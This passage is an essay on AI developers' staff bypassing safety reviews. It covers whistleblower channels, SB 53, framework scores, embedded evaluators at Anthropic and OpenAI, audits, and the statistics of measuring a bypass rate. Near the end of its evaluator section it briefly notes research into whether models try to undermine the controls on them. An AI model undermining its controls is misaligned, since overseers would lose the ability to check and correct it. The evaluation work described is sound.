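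| Fines for breaking the company's own framework | California | Breaking the rules costs too little |
| Internal safety teams and outside auditors | Six companies, by 31 December 2026 | Companies are poor judges of their own conduct |

None of these six measures targets the excuses people make for bypassing safety procedures. For example, an engineer who believes that a rival will release first can keep believing it with all of them in place.

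### Reporting a violation at Anthropic

Staff at Anthropic can report a suspected violation of the Responsible Scaling Policy anonymously or under their own name. They can send the report to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, or to at least one executive who doesn't report to that officer. If the report is about the officer, staff must be able to send it to a board member. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, keep a record and protect whoever made the report from retaliation. The board gets a quarterly update on all reports, including unsubstantiated ones. If a substantiated violation involves a material safety risk, Anthropic must tell the board promptly and may tell the public.

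The officer's other duties make this awkward, because he approves decisions to develop or release models and makes judgment calls about what the policy means. An engineer who thinks her colleagues have relabelled a new model as an update may therefore be asking him to overturn a reading he has already approved. She can go to the other executive, but the policy leaves its interpretation to the officer.

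AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, points out that Anthropic's published reporting policy covers only violations of the Responsible Scaling Policy. Other misconduct falls under separate policies, which Anthropic hadn't published. The reporting channel also seems to be open to research partners and organisations that evaluate Anthropic's models.

A way for staff to report concerns to the board could have helped in some of the cases at OpenAI, where staff took their warnings to executives who wanted to go faster. But the reports would have to reach the board quickly. If a report about a launch arrives in a quarterly update after the launch has happened, it can only help with the next one.

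Anthropic has also promised to commission an outside review, about once a year, of whether it followed the policy's main procedures. Of the measures here, this one addresses bypassing most directly. However, the review will cover compliance rather than results, so a company that had completed every form could pass it even if it had drifted in the way Barkett and colleagues describe.

### California's SB 53

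California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, turns some of these promises into legal duties. It protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish these employees for reporting a concern to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. They need only have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that a catastrophic risk poses a specific and substantial danger to the public.

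The law requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, so an employee who reports that her team skipped an evaluation its framework requires is reporting a breach of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports with officers and directors quarterly. If an employee sues and shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

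At Larkspur, SB 53 would protect the biologist who runs Heron's evaluation but perhaps not someone in marketing who sees an email about relabelling the model, although California's general whistleblower law might protect him. SB 53 also doesn't protect people who go to a newspaper, as the employees who warned about OpenAI's monitoring did.

A large developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the attorney general can bring the case. In the earlier example, a two-day delay cost Larkspur $200,000. A $1 million fine would outweigh that only if the chance of paying it were above 20 per cent. If the delay cost $10 million, the fine wouldn't outweigh it even if the company were certain to pay, although a court case would also damage the company's reputation. The company pays the fine, so the director who ordered the bypass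 may lose nothing.

The penalty also gives developers a reason to write vague frameworks, since a promise to take "appropriate" measures is hard to break. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, say it is still legally unclear what would count as a violation.

### Grading the frameworks

In a study published in December 2025, Stelling and colleagues assessed the frameworks of 12 developers against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave each framework a percentage score on every criterion and weighted some criteria more heavily in the total. One of the four groups of criteria, risk governance, includes the company's risk culture and whether staff can speak up.

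Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent overall and 20 per cent in risk governance. Most frameworks didn't mention a dedicated executive in charge of risk, and seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit.

Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best practice of any competitor on every criterion. If one developer scored 80 and 0 on two equally important criteria and another scored 0 and 80, each would average 40, but a company that copied the better of the two on each criterion would score 80. For the real frameworks, this figure was 54 per cent overall and 75 per cent for governance. Developers could therefore improve their governance rules a good deal by copying competitors, who have usually written a better rule already.

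Stelling and colleagues scored whether a written commitment was present, not how good it was, and they acknowledge that such commitments may not reflect what companies do. Larkspur could raise its score by adding a paragraph that encourages staff to raise concerns, even if nobody there behaved differently. A developer with careful habits but few written commitments would score badly. The scores also go out of date quickly. Anthropic has since replaced the policy that earned it 34 per cent.

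The wording of the documents still matters for measuring bypasses. Nobody can tell whether staff have broken a rule that leaves everything to their discretion, and most of the frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development.

### More people and more time

Two measures make sense if the workload view is right. In the first, OpenAI reportedly moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work in August 2026. AsiaOne says the executive responsible is Thibault Sottiaux, who oversees product development and had recently taken over securing the company's internal systems. It probably helps that the person who wants products to ship on time is also in charge of security. But the figure comes from a single anonymous source, and nobody has reported how long the transfer will last.

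The transfer could also move the pressure to other teams. If OpenAI expected the remaining three-quarters of its production engineers to do all the work the full group had done, each would have a third more to do and might skip more reviews. To know whether the transfer helped, OpenAI would have to count bypasses both in the teams that lost people and in those that gained them.

As a second measure, Anthropic has created a 14-day wait before its staff can use a newly trained frontier model for research, according to a December report by EconoTimes. Everyone knows about the wait in advance, so evaluators who need two more days no longer face pressure from impatient colleagues, at least if they finish within the 14 days. However, the wait covers research inside the company, and a launch date promised to customers would create the same pressure as before.

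### Evaluators inside Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. Their role would include helping "to verify adherence to safety practices and commitments" and reporting incidents, according to a passage quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026). If evaluators do this, they could discover bypasses that journalists would never hear about.

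Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had begun this work. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six METR employees have company equipment and desks. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) explains that Anthropic can't veto what they publish but can require them to redact some sensitive findings.

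Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's first large report from inside Anthropic. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about 15 interviews and took no payment. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's report is about how quickly Anthropic's models are improving, so it doesn't test whether staff follow procedures.

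METR disagreed publicly with its host, Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models it covered was low, but said the models might already have crossed one of Anthropic's early warning thresholds. A second opinion is valuable here because companies usually decide for themselves whether they have crossed a threshold, and relabelling is easiest in that decision. METR was also able to disclose whether its findings depended on evidence that Anthropic had redacted.

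Gyges argues that METR can't be a meaningful check because it is too small, has close social ties to AI companies and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. The last objection is the hardest to answer, because Anthropic could end METR's access, whereas a bank can't dismiss its government supervisor. The only real protection may be that METR would probably disclose this publicly, which would embarrass Anthropic.

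### Evaluators inside OpenAI

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The published terms are tighter than Anthropic's.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Limited to an agreed scope | A handful of models and selected evaluations |
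| Redactions | Anthropic can require some | OpenAI can request them for confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request them for non-public information |
| Other limits on publishing | No veto | Needs OpenAI's confirmation to use what employees say, unless it can establish the finding independently | Nothing about models that only OpenAI uses |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it and must approve the staff Transluce sends. In return, Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It will also give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board, which can delay a release. Reporting to the committee may be the most useful of these conditions, because it gives the directors a source of information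 other than the chief executive.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan to study whether OpenAI's models try to undermine the controls on them. Sam Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September, but by early December Apollo was complaining that OpenAI had narrowed the work. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) quotes Alex Meinke, who leads Apollo's research, as saying that OpenAI understood the work to cover only "one part of one model's training".

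In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the programme but thinks it falls short of Altman's promise. He says METR's first task is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. He thinks Goodfire's part resembles ordinary contract work because its main audience is OpenAI's researchers.

All four projects concern the behaviour of models, not whether OpenAI's staff ran the tests they were supposed to run. An evaluator who works in the building may still notice that a test meant to take two weeks took three days. But at OpenAI, Apollo would struggle to publish this if it knew only from conversations, without formal confirmation from OpenAI or its own evidence. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can at least disclose the refusal.

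### The White House deadlines and a proposal for audits

Reuters reported on 3 December 2026, in "Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor", that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls, which the auditors would use, are due a month later, by 31 January 2027. The deadlines follow from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments the companies signed in September. A company could meet the requirement for a safety team by setting up one that has no influence over its decisions.

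Brundage and colleagues proposed a more demanding audit in January 2026. Auditors would examine the whole company, including its security practices and how it makes safety decisions, and could read governance records and interview staff. The proposal has four levels of assurance. At the first, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, they see more private information and rely less on the company's statements. At the fourth, they could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do that. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for all frontier developers and say the most advanced should reach the second soon.

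They would repeat the audits, because a conclusion can go out of date within days and developers could easily prepare for auditors who came only once a year. They would occasionally assess slow-changing things, such as safety culture, in depth. A new release or a serious incident would trigger an extra review.

The proposal also includes safe harbours, which would legally protect safety researchers and auditors who act in good faith and follow good practice. Developers that report their own violations would need separate protection. This need is pressing under SB 53, because a company that admits to breaking its framework gives the attorney general grounds to seek a fine of up to $1 million. Lawmakers could reduce the fine for companies that confess early.

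American aviation has a similar system for individuals. A pilot who reports a violation within ten days to a confidential system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty, but only if the violation wasn't deliberate. The same rule at AI developers would encourage staff to report mistakes, but it wouldn't protect the engineer who knew about the evaluation and shipped Heron anyway. Someone would have to decide whether learning about deliberate bypasses is worth forgiving some of them.

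### A bypass rate

To find out whether any of these measures works, a developer would first need a number to track. The obvious one is the bypass rate:

bypass rate = reviews bypassed ÷ reviews required.

If Larkspur's rules required 400 code reviews last month and staff knowingly skipped or faked 40 of them, the rate was 10 per cent.

Both numbers in this fraction can be wrong. When a manager avoids a review by relabelling a new model as an update, the review is missing from both the count of required reviews and the count of bypasses. Suppose Larkspur's records show 50 required reviews and 5 bypasses, a rate of 10 per cent, but staff avoided 5 more reviews by relabelling. The true rate is 10 out of 55, or 18 per cent. Somebody independent therefore has to decide which reviews the rules required, without relying on the teams' labels.

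Bypasses are hard to count from logs alone. An engineer who approved a 500-line change after eight seconds almost certainly didn't read it, but a missing approval could be a bypass, an authorised exception or a software fault. Larkspur could have two people judge each doubtful case without knowing whether the team was using the new measure. It could also ask the engineers involved what happened, with a promise that nobody will punish them for their answers.

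Counting the reports that reach an internal channel would take much less work, but the count could easily move in the opposite direction from the number of bypasses. If Larkspur had 100 bypasses a year and staff reported a tenth of them, the count would be 10. If the company then protected people who speak up, bypasses might fall to 60 while the share reported rose to 40 per cent, and the count would be 24. A newspaper would write that violations had more than doubled in a year, when they had fallen by 40 per cent.

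In a 1996 study of medication errors in eight hospital units, Amy Edmondson found more recorded errors in the units with better leadership and more open teams, probably because nurses there were more willing to talk about mistakes. Similarly, a fall in reports at an AI developer may mean that staff have become less willing to report problems, particularly after someone has been dismissed for what they reported.

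Larkspur can separate the two effects by checking a random sample of reviews every month, whether or not anyone has complained. The sample gives the bypass rate. Comparing that rate with the number of reports shows what share of bypasses people report, which should rise if the channel works.

### How many reviews a test needs

Suppose Larkspur wants to know whether a new measure cuts the bypass rate from 10 per cent to 5. It gives the measure to one group and compares it with another. By the usual convention, the test should have 80 per cent power, meaning that it would detect a real fall of this size four times out of five. It should also use the 5 per cent level, so that if the measure did nothing, chance would produce a significant difference only one time in 20. These two choices correspond to the numbers 0.84 and 1.96 in the standard formula for the size of each group:

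(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.95) ÷ (0.10 − 0.05)² ≈ 431.

Larkspur needs about 430 reviews in each group, or 860 altogether. It would expect to find about 43 bypasses in one group and 22 in the other.

The number of reviews needed grows quickly as bypasses become rarer. To detect a fall from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, which is also a halving, Larkspur would need about 2,300 reviews in each group.

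A hundred engineers who each make five changes a week produce 500 code reviews a week, so even the larger test is feasible. Requests for exceptional access to a model's weights are less frequent, but a large developer could probably collect enough of them within months. Major launches are much rarer, and a developer with ten a year would need 86 years to reach 860.

The formula assumes that each review is independent of the others, and reviews by the same team aren't. One director may tolerate skipped reviews while another doesn't. If a team contributes m reviews and the similarity between them is ρ (0 if teammates are no more alike than strangers, 1 if they always do the same), the required number has to be multiplied by

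1 + (m − 1) × ρ.

With 50 reviews per team and a similarity of 0.05, the multiplier is 3.45, so each group needs almost 1,500 reviews from 30 teams, instead of 430 reviews. That small similarity would arise if, for instance, most teams had bypass rates between 3 and 17 per cent. A trial of two teams would be nearly worthless, however many reviews they did, because any difference might be due to their directors.

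### Introducing a measure one group at a time

Few developers have 60 comparable teams, and most would be reluctant to keep a promising safety measure from half of them. A staggered rollout, in which every team eventually gets the measure but in a random order, avoids both problems fairly well. The Norwegian trial of surgical checklists used this design. Larkspur could do the same with 12 teams in four groups of three. The measure might be a second approver who is always on call, so that nobody needs to borrow a login.

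| Teams | January | February | March | April | May |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Old | New | New | New | New |
| 4–6 | Old | Old | New | New | New |
| 7–9 | Old | Old | Old | New | New |
| 10–12 | Old | Old | Old | Old | New |

Each month, Larkspur compares the teams that have the new approver with those still waiting, and compares each team with its own earlier record. It makes both comparisons because other changes can affect the bypass rate at the same time. Suppose a launch in March makes everyone busier, and bypasses rise from 10 to 14 per cent in the waiting teams but fall from 10 to 8 per cent in the teams with the new approver. The measure's effect is then closer to 6 percentage points than 2, because the waiting teams show that the rate would otherwise have risen.

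If Larkspur checks 50 access requests per team each month, it will have checked 1,500 under each system by the end of May. This is about the number calculated above, but the requests come from only 12 teams. Comparing each team with its own past partly makes up for the small number of teams. How much it helps depends on how stable each team's habits are, which Larkspur could estimate from last year's logs before it starts.

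The checks should begin a month or two before the first team gets the new approver. Otherwise staff might behave better because they were being checked, and the new approver would get the credit. Larkspur should also publish its plan in advance, including its definition of a bypass, so that it can't choose a more favorable one after seeing the results. Engineers who change teams halfway through will make the comparison slightly less accurate, and teams that are still waiting may hear about the new approver and resent the old system more.

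A trial like this could also help decide between the explanations. If the on-call approver makes borrowed logins rare, people were probably borrowing them because the official way was too slow. If people still borrow logins as often as before, Larkspur might next tell randomly chosen teams that it checks every login, which should reduce borrowing if people had been counting on nobody noticing.

An outside evaluator would be better placed to run the trial than the company, which would like its own measure to succeed. METR's team at Anthropic may already have enough access to take a random sample of the logs, and Anthropic could publish the resulting rate in the annual review of its procedures. A single percentage would not reveal how the models work, so Anthropic would have little reason to redact it.

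### Launches

None of this helps much with the most important decisions. There are too few major launches for a trial, and ten launches in a row without a bypass would be weak evidence, as the shuttle's safe flights were. The documented cases at OpenAI also mostly involved executives who hurried or overruled their staff, which counting unread code reviews would not detect.

A developer would have to investigate every launch, not just a sample. An outsider could compare the time planned for each test with the time it took, and read any written objections and the replies to them. It would also help if the developer recorded, before testing begins, what result would delay the launch. If the evaluators then get that result and the model goes on sale anyway, the company will at least have to explain why it changed its decision.
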